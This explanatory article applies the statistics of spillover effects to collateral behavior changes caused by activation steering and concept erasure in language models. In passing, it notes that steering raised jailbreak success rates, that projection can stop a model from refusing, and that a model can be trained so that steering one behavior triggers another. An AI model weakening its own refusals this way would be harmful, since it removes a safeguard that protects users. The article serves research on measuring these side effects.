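# Measuring collateral behavioral changes when a model intervention targets one attribute

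## What is a targeted intervention on a model, and what counts as collateral change?

Engineers can change one attribute of a trained AI model, such as the length of its answers or how readily it refuses requests, without retraining it. In steering, they strengthen or weaken a behavior by adding a chosen direction to the model's internal activations while it runs. In concept erasure, they edit the model or its representations so that nobody can read a chosen concept from them and the model no longer produces it. The behavior they want to change is the target behavior. Other behaviors often change too, and any such change that the intervention causes, good or bad, is a collateral change. Economists study a similar effect, called a spillover, in which treating one person affects another, and they have worked out ways to measure it.

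Suppose a company steers its assistant toward concise answers. The answers get shorter, as intended, but they also lose phrases like "I'm not certain, but", so a guess about a drug dose now reads like a fact. The company didn't intend this second change, and a test of answer length would not detect it.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, typically thousands, called its activation. An attention block and an MLP block in each layer each compute an update and add it to a running total called the residual stream (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *Steer2Edit*). The last layer turns that total into probabilities for the next token. The model's weights are the numbers that determine how each block computes its update, and unlike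 activations, they stay the same from prompt to prompt.

An activation is a list of thousands of numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and move it in some direction. Much of the work on steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that an abstract concept corresponds roughly to a direction in this space. Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

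In an invented two-dimensional model, the direction for concision is (4, −3) and the direction for expressed uncertainty is (0, 2). Their dot product is 4 × 0 + (−3) × 2 = −6, and their lengths are 5 and 2, so their cosine similarity is −6/10, or −0.6. Because the similarity is negative, a step toward concision also moves the model partly away from expressed uncertainty.

Real models do seem to have a direction for expressed uncertainty. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, extracted one from each of three open models with seven to eight billion parameters. Adding it made answers more hesitant and subtracting it made them more assertive on all three sets of trivia-style questions they tried. Directions extracted from different question sets also had high cosine similarity from the middle layers on. The size of the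 effect can differ between prompts, though. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) describes a similar experiment that amplified twenty internal features linked to uncertainty in Qwen3-4B. As the amplification increased, answers about improbable events became steadily less certain, while answers about probable events changed a little and then levelled off.

### Building a direction and adding it

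Researchers usually find a direction by taking a difference of means. They collect pairs of prompts or texts, one with the behavior and one without, run them through the model and record the activations at one layer. They then average each group and subtract the mean without the behavior from the mean with it. In the toy model, if two concise texts give (5, 1) and (7, 3), their mean is (6, 2), and if two verbose texts give (1, 4) and (3, 6), their mean is (2, 5). The difference is (4, −3), the concision direction from before. Scaling it to length 1 gives v = (0.8, −0.6).

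Steering then replaces each activation h with

h' = h + αv

where α sets the strength. With α = 5, the activation (2, 5) becomes (6, 2), so a typical verbose activation has turned into a typical concise one. Its second coordinate, which here stands for expressed uncertainty, has fallen from 5 to 2. That fall equals α times the cosine similarity, 5 × (−0.6) = −3, and it is the same for every activation. The arithmetic holds only at the layer where the vector goes in. Later layers are nonlinear, so a shift of −3 need not produce a matching change in the text, and a cosine similarity of 0 does not guarantee that the text's hedging stays as it was.

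*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists the common recipes: Activation Addition takes the difference within a single pair, Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs, and Inference-Time Intervention works inside individual attention heads. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) averaged over about fifty pairs per behavior and added the result at every token, at one layer near the middle of the model.

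Azizi, Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, built a concision direction for real models to shorten the step-by-step reasoning that some write before they answer. They took 50 mathematics questions, paired the model's own long reasoning with a terse version by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and averaged the differences in activations at the final token. Adding the resulting vector cut reasoning length by up to 67% with no loss of accuracy.

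In the example pair, the long version has 603 tokens and includes "Wait, let me double-check my calculations", while the short version has 251 tokens and no similar remark. The texts differ in length, in expressed doubt and in which model wrote them, and a difference of means picks up all three. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) treats this as a general problem, because contrasting prompts often differ in syntax, answer format or framing as well as in the intended concept, and the resulting direction may encode those differences instead. Some methods mix attributes deliberately. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) describes one that sorts reasoning steps by function and counts "reflection" steps as verbose, so steering the model away from verbosity also, almost by construction, steers it away from reconsidering its work.

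### Projecting a direction out, and editing weights

Instead of adding v, one can remove whatever part of the activation lies along it:

h' = h − (h·v)v

Here h·v is the dot product, which measures how far h extends along v. The toy activations (2, 5) and (6, 2) have dot products of −1.4 and 3.6 with v, and projection moves both to (3.12, 4.16). The uncertainty coordinate falls from 5 to 4.16 in the first case and rises from 2 to 4.16 in the second. Adding a vector shifts every activation by the same amount, but projection can increase a second behavior on one prompt and decrease it on another.

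Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) compare both kinds of intervention in *SteeringSafety*. Their projection method works at the input of every layer and at the output of the attention and MLP blocks, so that later computation cannot easily add the direction back. Plain projection sets the component along the direction to zero, while one variant sets it to the level typical of texts without the behavior. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* that projection can erase a direction but cannot amplify or merely weaken it. It is therefore better suited to stopping a model from refusing than to making its answers slightly shorter. Many concept erasure methods refine this operation.

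Weight editing changes the model itself, so it affects every later user, whereas steering ends when one stops adding the vector. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes both with one formula. An ordinary linear step in a model computes Wh + b, where h is the input, W is a matrix of weights and b is a fixed vector. Steering adds αv, which amounts to changing b, so the shift is the same for every input. Editing the matrix replaces W with W + ΔW, so the shift, ΔWh, depends on the input. An edit can therefore barely affect the model's behavior on some prompts and change it a great deal on others. Sun and colleagues combine the two methods by using a steering vector to decide which attention heads and neurons to edit, and by how much.

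### From a behavior to a number

Researchers need scores to tell whether concision went up or uncertainty went down. Some behaviors are easy to score. A benchmark with known answers gives an accuracy, and a yes-or-no behavior gives a rate, such as the share of harmful requests with which a model complies. Tone, thoroughness and doubt have no correct answers to check against, so researchers usually use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs. Ong and colleagues had a judge rate each answer from 1 to 4 on each of 67 behaviors. They averaged the four ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it, so probabilities of 10, 20, 40 and 30% make a score of 2.9. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, showed their judge two answers at a time and asked which displayed a style more strongly.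 When they told Llama-3.1-8B to be friendly, the judge found its answers more professional than neutral ones in only 37.6% of 500 comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

Each of these numbers is only a proxy for the behavior. Automatic checks can count the wrong thing. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports that a checker for present-tense writing mainly looked for past-tense verbs, so it passed text in the future tense. Human raters also disagree. In examples from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five annotators rated the confidence of a sentence that began "If I recall correctly" anywhere from 45 to 65 out of 100. Model judges can agree with each other without agreeing with people. Ong and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.93 between the scores of two judges from different model families. But when one author rated fifteen behaviors,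 the correlation with the judge ranged from 0.30 to 1.00 and met their own standard of 0.70 on only four.

The concise assistant's uncertainty score may fall because short answers have less room for hedges, even if each remaining claim is as cautious as before. Cho and colleagues matched the lengths of the answers they compared, and dropped "concise" from their list of styles for this reason. Matching lengths is not possible when length is the target, so one would have to compare how the model hedges the claims that appear in both the long and the short version.

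The other problem is that the uncertainty a model expresses can differ from its actual uncertainty. Ji and colleagues measured actual uncertainty by sampling many answers to the same question and checking how much their meanings varied, and found that it correlated only moderately with expressed uncertainty. A steered model that hedges less may still give widely varying answers when asked the same question repeatedly, and a hedging score doesn't measure that variation.

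### Change, damage, failure and breakdown

Suppose the judge's average score for expressed uncertainty falls from 2.9 to 2.4 after the company steers its assistant. The fall is a collateral change if the answers did get shorter and still read well, and if the steered model scores lower than the unsteered model on the same prompts by more than chance would explain.

A collateral change counts as collateral damage only if someone judges it harmful, and that judgment depends on what the model is for. Fewer hedges might improve a quiz game but make a medical assistant much worse. More hedging can also have mixed effects. When Ji and colleagues adjusted a Llama model's expressed uncertainty to match how much its answers varied, confident false answers fell from 32% to 22% on average, but refusals to answer rose from 19% to 28% and correct answers fell by about two points.

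Published measures combine the two ideas differently. Siu and colleagues take the root mean square of the changes across all off-target datasets, so a ten-point gain counts as much as a ten-point loss. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, orient each metric so that higher is better and count only a fall as degradation. That works for mathematics scores, but using it for hedging would require an argument about which direction is better. Nguyen and colleagues define "collateral damage" as the expected squared shift of an activation along directions other than the target's. In one model, its correlation with accuracy was stronger than −0.9 on six benchmarks. It is still a distance inside the model, and it can be large even when no one has observed a harmful behavior.

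An unchanged uncertainty score can also mislead, because the steering may have failed. Sun and colleagues ran Azizi and colleagues' concision method on another model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and set the steering strength with the method's own safety formula. Average reasoning length on 500 mathematics problems went from 6,675 tokens to 6,715. Because the model never became concise, finding no drop in uncertainty there would not show how concision affects uncertainty. Ong and colleagues found that 15 to 20 of their 67 behaviors, depending on the model, failed their test for reliable steering.

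Steering too strongly makes the text incoherent. Xu and colleagues give the example of a restaurant review that reads "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##". A judge would find no hedging in that, so a careless analyst could record a drop in uncertainty. To separate movement on the target from breakdown, Xu and colleagues look at the probabilities that the model assigns to two matched answers, one with the target attribute and one without. The ratio of the two measures preference for the attribute, and their sum measures how much probability the model still assigns to sensible answers. If steering takes them from 3% and 1% to 0.06% and 0.01% (invented figures), the ratio doubles from 3:1 to 6:1, but the sum falls from 4% to 0.07%. In their experiments, the sum was highest near zero steering and declined as the strength grew in either direction. Mild breakdown is harder to spot than obvious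 nonsense, and it can move many scores together, so a long list of apparent collateral changes may come from a general loss of coherence.

### What the usual tests leave out

Most steering experiments check the target and one or two measures of general capability. Azizi and colleagues reported length, accuracy and speed on mathematics problems. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) tracked capability with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) used 2,000 MMLU questions to check general capability. Yang and colleagues note that AxBench, a benchmark with 500 steering targets, measures only fluency and instruction following beyond the target.

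These checks are reasonable for catching breakdown but poor at finding other changes. A mathematics benchmark scores only the final number, so a model that has stopped writing "let me double-check" still gets full credit if the number is right. On a multiple-choice exam, the answer is a single letter, which leaves no room to hedge. The concise assistant could keep its old scores on both even if it no longer admitted doubt about anything.

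Some indirect evidence suggests that this loss is likely. Ong and colleagues found that steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made its answers disclose more uncertainty. Their rubric for minimal answers also counts leaving out unrequested caveats as part of the behavior. Neither shows how large the drop would be in a model steered to be concise.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports accuracy on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, across several models, steered behaviors and steering strengths. The largest changes in accuracy were typically below five percentage points. But jailbreak attacks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, succeeded more often under the same kind of steering.

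## How do economists define the effect of a treatment on those who did not receive it?

Economists and biostatisticians start from the effect of a treatment on the person who gets it. Each person i has two potential outcomes: Y_i(1) with the treatment and Y_i(0) without it. The effect on that person is Y_i(1) − Y_i(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes, since a person either gets the treatment or doesn't. But if a coin flip decides who gets it, the two groups are alike on average, and the difference between their mean outcomes estimates the average effect.

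Anyone who writes Y_i(1) assumes that person i's outcome depends on person i's treatment and not on anyone else's. Statisticians call this no interference, and it is one half of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). The other half is that the treatment comes in a single version, so that every dose is equally strong.

Interference is common. Aronow, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data*, give the example of fertilizer that literally spills from one plot of land into the next. Vaccines are the standard medical example. Vaccinating a person also benefits their neighbours, because the vaccinated person is less likely to catch the disease and, as *Simulations for designing and interpreting intervention trials in infectious diseases* notes, may also be less infectious after catching it.

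With interference, a person's potential outcome depends on everybody's treatment. It is written Y_i(w), where w is a string of zeros and ones with one entry per person. Hu, Li and Wager (2021), in *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects*, point out that each of n people has 2^n potential outcomes. In a village of twenty, that is 1,048,576 per person. One could define an effect as the difference between any two, so "the effect of the vaccine" no longer has one obvious definition.

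### What a plain comparison misses

A cholera vaccine trial in rural Bangladesh shows how much can go wrong. The trial gave some people vaccine and others a placebo. Ali, Emch and colleagues (2005), in *Herd immunity conferred by killed oral cholera vaccines in Bangladesh*, later sorted the participants by the share of people around them who had been vaccinated. These are the cases per 1,000 people over a year in the neighbourhoods with the lowest and highest coverage:

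| Coverage | Vaccinated | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Under 28% | 2.66 | 7.01 |
| Over 50% | 1.27 | 1.47 |

The placebo group in high-coverage neighbourhoods had about a fifth of the cholera that the placebo group had in low-coverage neighbourhoods, probably because the vaccine had protected them too. That protection would have removed most of the difference between the vaccinated and placebo groups in the high-coverage neighbourhoods, where they had 1.27 and 1.47 cases respectively. Someone who compared only those two figures would wrongly conclude that the vaccine barely works.

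The error can also go the other way. Aronow and colleagues discuss an experiment in Kenya in which Haushofer and Shapiro (2018) gave about $400 in cash to half the households in some villages and to none in others. Three years later, recipients were consuming $235 a month and their neighbours who got no cash were consuming $188, a gap of $47. Households in the villages without the programme were consuming $217, so most of the gap, $29, came from the neighbours being worse off.

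### Direct, indirect, total and overall effects

Hudgens and Halloran (2008), in *Toward Causal Inference with Interference*, used the cholera data to motivate definitions that most later work builds on. They write Ȳ(1; α) for the average outcome of a vaccinated person in a group where a share α is vaccinated, Ȳ(0; α) for that of an unvaccinated person, and Ȳ(α) for that of a member regardless of vaccination status. The formulas below follow the notation of *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes*, with α for low coverage and α′ for high coverage. Because the outcome is disease, each effect subtracts the average under better protection from the average under worse protection, so a positive number means fewer cases.

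| Effect | Formula | Cases prevented per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, at low coverage | Ȳ(0; α) − Ȳ(1; α) | 7.01 − 2.66 = 4.35 |
| Direct, at high coverage | Ȳ(0; α′) − Ȳ(1; α′) | 1.47 − 1.27 = 0.20 |
| Indirect, for the unvaccinated | Ȳ(0; α) − Ȳ(0; α′) | 7.01 − 1.47 = 5.54 |
| Indirect, for the vaccinated | Ȳ(1; α) − Ȳ(1; α′) | 2.66 − 1.27 = 1.39 |
| Total | Ȳ(0; α) − Ȳ(1; α′) | 7.01 − 1.27 = 5.74 |
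| Overall | Ȳ(α) − Ȳ(α′) | depends on exact coverage |

The direct effect is the effect of changing a person's own vaccination while holding coverage fixed. The indirect effect, or spillover, is the effect of changing coverage while holding the person's own vaccination fixed. The total effect is the effect of changing both, and it equals the sum of the other two if the second is measured after the first change has been made. Raising coverage first and then vaccinating the person gives 5.54 + 0.20 = 5.74. Vaccinating first and then raising coverage gives 4.35 + 1.39 = 5.74. Adding 4.35 and 5.54, which are both measured from the starting point, gives 9.89, which is more cases than there were to prevent. Because the direct effect varies with coverage, an estimate of it means little unless the coverage level is also reported.

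The overall effect is the difference in average risk between whole communities. If coverage is exactly 25% in one community and 60% in the other, and everyone unvaccinated has the placebo group's risk, the average risk is 0.25 × 2.66 + 0.75 × 7.01 = 5.92 per 1,000 in the first and 0.60 × 1.27 + 0.40 × 1.47 = 1.35 per 1,000 in the second. The overall effect is therefore about 4.57 per 1,000. A health ministry deciding how much vaccine to buy probably cares most about this figure.

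The same arithmetic applies to the Kenyan villages, with the signs reversed because more consumption is better. The direct effect is 235 − 188 = $47, the indirect effect on neighbours is 188 − 217 = −$29, and the total effect is 235 − 217 = $18, which is again the sum of the two. Average consumption in the treated villages was $211, so the overall effect was 211 − 217 = −$6. Reporting only the overall effect would suggest that the cash did almost nothing, even though it left recipients consuming $47 more than their neighbours.

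Official estimates often count only the cases that a vaccine prevents in the people who receive it. *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* shows that this count is a lower bound on the total cases prevented, as long as the indirect effect is not negative. The bound can be far below the total. With 600 people vaccinated out of 1,000, a direct effect of 0.20 per 1,000 comes to 0.12 cases, compared with the 4.57 above. When the indirect effect is harmful, as in Kenya, the direct effect overstates the benefit.

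The Bangladesh trial randomly assigned individuals to vaccine or placebo, but it did not randomize coverage across neighbourhoods. Coverage depended on how many residents took part, and places where many people join a vaccine trial may also have cleaner water or better-informed families. Randomization therefore supports the trial's estimates of direct effects but not its estimates of indirect effects. To support both, researchers can randomly assign groups to coverage levels and then randomly assign people within each group to treatment.

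### Spillover that stays within groups

Hudgens and Halloran's definitions require groups to compare. If everyone in a country could affect everyone else, the country would be a single group with a single level of coverage, and there would be no other group to compare it with. So they assume partial interference, which means that one person's treatment can affect others in the same group in any way but cannot affect anyone in another group. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* treats this as the usual replacement for the assumption of no interference, which rarely holds for infections.

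With fifty villages of twenty people, the assumption reduces each person's potential outcomes from 2^1000 to about a million. That is still far too many to estimate one by one, so Ȳ(0; α) averages over all the ways of vaccinating a share α of the village. The average hides differences that depend on which people are treated. Aronow and colleagues imagine two business partners in one of the Kenyan villages whose firm does much better if both receive cash than if only one does. Whether both partners receive cash could affect a third household, even if the share of treated households is the same.

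The partial interference assumption often holds only roughly. People travel between villages and carry infections with them. If a low-coverage village gets some protection from a high-coverage village next door, their outcomes will be more alike than they would be without that spillover, and the estimated indirect effect will be too small.

### Exposure mappings, and why the weights differ

Sometimes there are no separate groups, only a network. In a school, most students link to most others through some chain of friends. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, deal with this using an exposure mapping, a rule that takes everyone's treatments and returns the level of exposure that one person receives. Their application was an anti-conflict programme that trained selected students in randomly chosen schools, and the question was whether the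 training reached their friends. A simple mapping for that case has four levels:

- treated, with at least one treated friend
- treated, with no treated friend
- untreated, with at least one treated friend
- untreated, with no treated friend

The spillover on untreated students is then the average outcome at the third level minus the average at the fourth. A mapping that records only a student's own treatment, ignoring friends, brings back the no-interference assumption. At the other extreme, a mapping that gives every possible assignment its own level would leave nothing out, but each level would occur at most once, so there would be no averages to compare. The researcher has to choose a mapping between these extremes, and that choice assumes something about how influence spreads. If friends of friends matter too, the four-level mapping puts some affected students in the "no treated friend"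 level, which may bias the estimate.

Even with the right mapping, a plain comparison of levels can fail, because random treatment does not give everyone the same chance of each exposure. Suppose a school has 100 students with one friend each and 100 with four, and each student has a 1/5 chance of entering the programme. The probability of being untreated but having at least one treated friend is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for a student with one friend and 0.8 × (1 − 0.8⁴) ≈ 0.47 for a student with four. So this exposed group will have about 16 students with one friend and 47 with four, while the unexposed group, who are untreated and have no treated friends, will have about 64 and 33.

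Now suppose the programme has no effect, and students with four friends report ten conflicts a year while the others report four. The exposed group averages (16 × 4 + 47 × 10)/63 ≈ 8.5 conflicts and the unexposed group (64 × 4 + 33 × 10)/97 ≈ 6.0. The programme would appear to have caused about two and a half extra conflicts per student, but only because students with four friends were more likely to have a treated friend.

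Aronow and Samii correct this by weighting each student by one over the probability of the exposure that the student actually received. The 16 exposed students with one friend each count 1/0.16 = 6.25 times, and the 47 with four friends count about 2.1 times each, so each group represents 100 students. The weighted average is then 7 among both exposed and unexposed students, and the false effect disappears. Because the experimenter ran the draw, they can calculate these probabilities exactly or approximate them by repeating the draw many times on a computer. Weighting cannot correct for students with no friends, who can never have a treated friend, so the comparison has to leave them out. A student whose exposure was very unlikely gets a very large weight, which makes the estimate noisy.

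### What a unit sends and what it receives

*Inward and Outward Spillover Effects of One Unit's Treatment on Network Neighbors* (Fang, Airoldi and Forastiere, 2026) distinguishes two spillover effects. The inward effect, discussed so far, is what happens to a person when the people around them are treated. The outward effect is what happens to the people around a person when that person is treated. Both average the effect of treating one unit on the outcome of one neighbour, and they differ only in the order of averaging. The outward effect is averaged over each sender's neighbours and then over senders, while the inward effect is averaged over each receiver's neighbours and then over receivers.

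That can change the sign of the effect. Fang and colleagues give an example with a central unit linked to four outer ones. The central unit could be a manager and the outer ones her four assistants. Training the manager raises each assistant's output by 1. Training an assistant lowers the manager's output by 1, perhaps because the assistant then asks for more of her time.

As a sender, the manager has an average effect of +1 on her neighbours, and each assistant has an effect of −1 on the manager, their only neighbour. The outward effect is therefore (1 − 1 − 1 − 1 − 1)/5 = −3/5. As a receiver, the manager gets an average of −1 from the trained assistants, and each assistant gets +1 from the manager, so the inward effect is (−1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = +3/5. Both calculations use the same eight effects but weight them differently. The manager's four effects on her assistants together get one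 fifth of the weight in the outward average, whereas each of them gets one fifth in the inward average.

The two averages are equal if all the pairwise effects are equal or if everyone has the same number of neighbours. Otherwise, the choice depends on the question. A person who wants to know how much their vaccinated neighbours protect them needs the inward effect, while an official deciding whom to vaccinate first needs the outward effect, preferably for each candidate separately.

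Hu and colleagues avoid the conflict by adding instead of averaging. Their average indirect effect sums what each unit's treatment does to all the others, then averages these sums over units. Here the manager contributes +4 and each assistant −1, so the result is (4 − 4)/5 = 0. Summing the effects each unit receives gives the same average. Hu and colleagues prove that, when treatments are independent, this indirect effect plus the average direct effect equals the rate at which the average outcome changes as everyone's chance of treatment rises slightly. Zero is the correct indirect effect for a policy question about that change, but it describes the office poorly because every link there has an effect.

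### A comparison with the wrong sign

An exposure mapping discards information. Two people with one vaccinated neighbour each have the same exposure, even if one neighbour rarely leaves home and the other drives the school bus. Leung (2026), in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects Using Exposure Contrasts*, studies the exposure contrast, which is the average outcome at one exposure level minus the average outcome at another. Even in a randomized trial, this contrast can have the opposite sign to every unit-level effect it is supposed to summarize.

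This happens only if the mapping misses part of the interference and the treatments of different units are correlated.

Suppose Ann is unvaccinated and has three neighbours. Vaccinating Ben or Cal gives her 1 point of protection each, and vaccinating Dee, the bus driver, gives her 3. The points add up, so vaccinating another neighbour always helps Ann. In each of many identical neighbourhoods, a researcher flips a coin to decide whether to vaccinate both Ben and Cal or only Dee. The researcher uses the number of vaccinated neighbours as the exposure. Ann has 2 points with two vaccinated neighbours and 3 with one, so the contrast is 2 − 3 = −1, and an extra vaccinated neighbour appears to harm her.

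Removing either condition gives the contrast the correct sign. If all three neighbours gave 1 point each, only the count would matter, and the contrast would be 2 − 1 = +1. If instead a separate coin flip decided each neighbour's vaccination, the pairs would be Ben and Cal (2 points), Ben and Dee (4), and Cal and Dee (4), averaging 10/3. The single neighbours would average (1 + 1 + 3)/3 = 5/3, and the contrast would be +5/3.

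The problem arises because going from "Dee" to "Ben and Cal" adds two vaccinations but removes one that had a larger effect. Leung proves that when treatments are independent and the exposure is a count, the contrast is an average of comparisons in which nobody loses treatment. This holds even when people have different chances of treatment, but it can fail when the exposure is not a count. If a score gives 3 points for one's own treatment and 2 for each treated neighbour, then a score of 3 means only one's own treatment and a score of 4 means two treated neighbours. Moving from 3 to 4 adds two neighbours' treatments but removes one's own, and Leung constructs a case in which this contrast has the wrong sign even though treatments are independent.

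The problem also arises with simple mappings, as in another of Leung's examples, where the exposure is just a person's own treatment. People come in pairs, each gains 1 from being treated and 2 from having a treated partner, and the trial treats exactly one person in each pair. The treated person ends up with 1 and the untreated person with 2. Comparing treated with untreated people therefore gives −1, although everyone gains from being treated. Hu and colleagues had raised a related worry about Hudgens and Halloran's direct effect. With ten doses for a village of twenty, a vaccinated person has nine vaccinated neighbours and an unvaccinated person has ten, so the people being compared also have slightly different surroundings. This difference can determine the sign of the result in a pair, though it hardly matters in a village of twenty.

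Leung gives several other conditions that rule out a reversal. In trials that randomize coverage across groups and then randomize treatment independently within them, the indirect, total and overall effects cannot be reversed, whatever form the interference takes. When treatments are correlated, a reversal is still ruled out for some mappings if the effects the mapping covers are always larger than the effects it leaves out. For a mapping that records only a person's own treatment, this means that the smallest direct effect must exceed the largest spillover. This is plausible for many vaccines, but the cholera figures at high coverage are a reason not to assume it.

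The statistician Fredrik Sävje disputes that the reversal is a defect. He argued in 2024 that researchers should use exposure mappings only to define the effect they want, without assuming that the mapping captures all interference, and that the contrast keeps its sign in a randomized trial without further conditions. His proof requires every comparison between the two exposure levels, including swaps, to have the same sign. That guarantee holds under its assumption but doesn't apply to Ann, because Ben and Cal against Dee gives −1, while Ben and Dee against Cal gives +3. Leung objects that such cases will be common. The disagreement is about what the contrast should measure. For a choice between a programme that vaccinates Ben and Cal and one that vaccinates Dee, −1 is the right value for Ann. Most people who report a "spillover effect of one more treated neighbour" mean something else,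 and for them Leung's conditions are the ones to check.

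## Does the spillover framework fit the behaviors of a single model?

The usual definitions of spillover start from a set of units, such as villagers or students, that can each receive a treatment and each have an outcome. A steered model has no obvious set of such units, because a researcher adds one vector to one model and scores many behaviors in its answers. Hardt and Recht (2021), in the machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, note that the choice of units varies with the application. At least three choices are reasonable here, and whether a concise assistant's loss of hedges counts as spillover depends on which one the researcher makes.

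| Units | Treatment | Outcome | Interference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviors | Steering one behavior | That behavior's own score | Yes, if another behavior's score changes |
| Prompts | Adding a vector | All the scores for one answer | Almost none |
| Vectors and behaviors | Adding one or more vectors | Each behavior's score | Yes, if several vectors affect the same score |

### Behaviors as the units

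Suppose each behavior is a unit, like a villager. Steering toward concision treats the concision unit and leaves its neighbour, expressed uncertainty, untreated. If the uncertainty score falls anyway, one unit's treatment has affected another unit's outcome. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) reason this way in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*. They steer a model's answers about climate toward one value, such as factual accuracy or social justice, and call the effect on the other values spillover. The advantage of this approach is that it already has terms for direct, indirect and total effects.

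The links between behaviors would then be part of the model, as friendships are part of a school, and training can create them. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes a model trained to couple two behaviors. Steering it toward one produced the other in up to 60%, 90% and 70% of cases in three versions of the experiment, depending on the layer and steering strength. Steering did not produce the second behavior in a model without that training.

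Fang and colleagues describe two ways spillover occurs between people. The treatment can spread, as when someone passes a coupon to a friend, or the outcome can, as when a vaccinated person stays healthy and so infects nobody. Both have a counterpart in the concise assistant. The concision vector may point partly away from expressed uncertainty, as it did in the toy model, so adding it also applies a small amount of a second treatment. Or the spillover may come from the outcome, with answers losing their hedges because they are short.

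A researcher could test for the first route by removing the untargeted behavior's direction from the steering vector before adding it. In *Behavioral Couplings*, a vector altered this way still raised the targeted behavior to 100%, so the test need not make the steering ineffective. To test for the second route, the researcher could make an unsteered model write answers as short as the steered model's, for example with a word limit, and count the hedges.

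### Prompts as the units

Medical researchers would probably set up the problem differently. If a blood pressure drug also causes headaches, they treat the patient as the unit and blood pressure and headaches as two outcomes, rather than describing the headaches as interference between parts of the body.

Prompts can take the place of patients. The model answers each prompt with or without the steering vector, and a judge scores the answer on every behavior. The assumption of no interference then requires only that steering the model on one prompt doesn't change its answer to another. This is nearly always true, because steering doesn't change the weights and separate conversations share no text. Treating two messages in the same conversation as separate prompts would break the assumption, since the model reads its own earlier answer.

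*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) explains a small technical exception. Servers process requests from several users in one batch. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which is occasionally enough to change an answer. Calculations that don't depend on batch size fix the problem.

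SUTVA also assumes that the treatment comes in a single version, and this assumption needs more care. Steering at strength 2 and steering at strength 6 are different treatments, and two concision vectors built from different texts are also different treatments.

The ordinary statistics of experiments apply when prompts are the units. Ong and colleagues describe their results as behaviors affecting other behaviors, but their significance tests treat prompts as the units. They compute an effect for each of up to 96 prompts, average the effects, and compare that average with how much the effects vary between prompts.

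Some psychologists and economists call a second outcome a spillover, though statisticians would not. *How to Measure Behavioral Spillovers* (Galizzi and Whitmarsh, 2019) defines a behavioral spillover as the effect that a change in one behavior has on a different, later behavior of the same person. For example, an evening run may encourage someone to eat well, or it may make them feel that they have earned some cake. *Looking at Spillovers in the Mirror* describes an experiment in which researchers paid people £0.02 or £0.10 for each step on a stepping machine and then studied how much they ate. The spillover is the average of the second behavior in the paid group minus its average in an unpaid control group.

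Galizzi and Whitmarsh also define an elasticity, the percentage change in the second behavior divided by the percentage change in the first. If steering cuts answers from 300 words to 150 and hedges from 4 per answer to 3, the elasticity is 25/50, or 0.5. This works for counts but not for a judge's scores from 1 to 4. A fall from 2 to 1.5 is a 25% drop, but on a scale from 0 to 3 the same fall would be from 1 to 0.5, a 50% drop.

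Behavioral spillover is the closest precedent for collateral change, but Galizzi and Whitmarsh require the second behavior to follow the first, which makes it easier to argue that the first caused it. Even then, if people are paid to adopt one behavior and later eat differently, one has to assume that the payment did not affect eating in some other way. When a vector steers a model toward brevity, brevity and lack of hedging appear together in the answer, so the experiment estimates the vector's effect on hedging but does not show whether brevity was the reason.

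### Vectors that receive treatment and behaviors that show it

In some studies, the units that receive the treatment differ in kind from the units whose outcomes are measured. *Bipartite Causal Inference with Interference* (Zigler and Papadogeorgou, 2018) studies how emissions-reducing equipment at 473 American power plants affects hospital admissions for cardiovascular disease in 23,458 zip codes. Interference arises because each plant's pollution drifts to many zip codes and each zip code receives pollution from many plants, not because one person's admission causes another's.

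Steering resembles the power plant example more than a vaccine trial. Engineers add a vector to the activations instead of treating expressed uncertainty directly, and the vector's effect passes through the later layers to the behaviors the judge scores. The vectors correspond to the power plants and the behaviors to the zip codes.

In this setting, the researcher has to choose which effect counts as direct. Zigler and Papadogeorgou let the researcher name a "key-associated" plant for each zip code, such as the closest or the largest one upwind, and define the direct effect as the effect of treating that plant. Similarly, a concision vector is associated with the concision score because someone built it from concise texts, but it may change another attribute more than concision.

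*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes vectors built for several traits of an AI agent, including autonomy, tool use and deference to the user. The autonomy vector raised measured autonomy by 0.94 standard deviations and measured tool use by 1.00. Calling the change in autonomy the direct effect and the change in tool use the spillover is a choice of labels.

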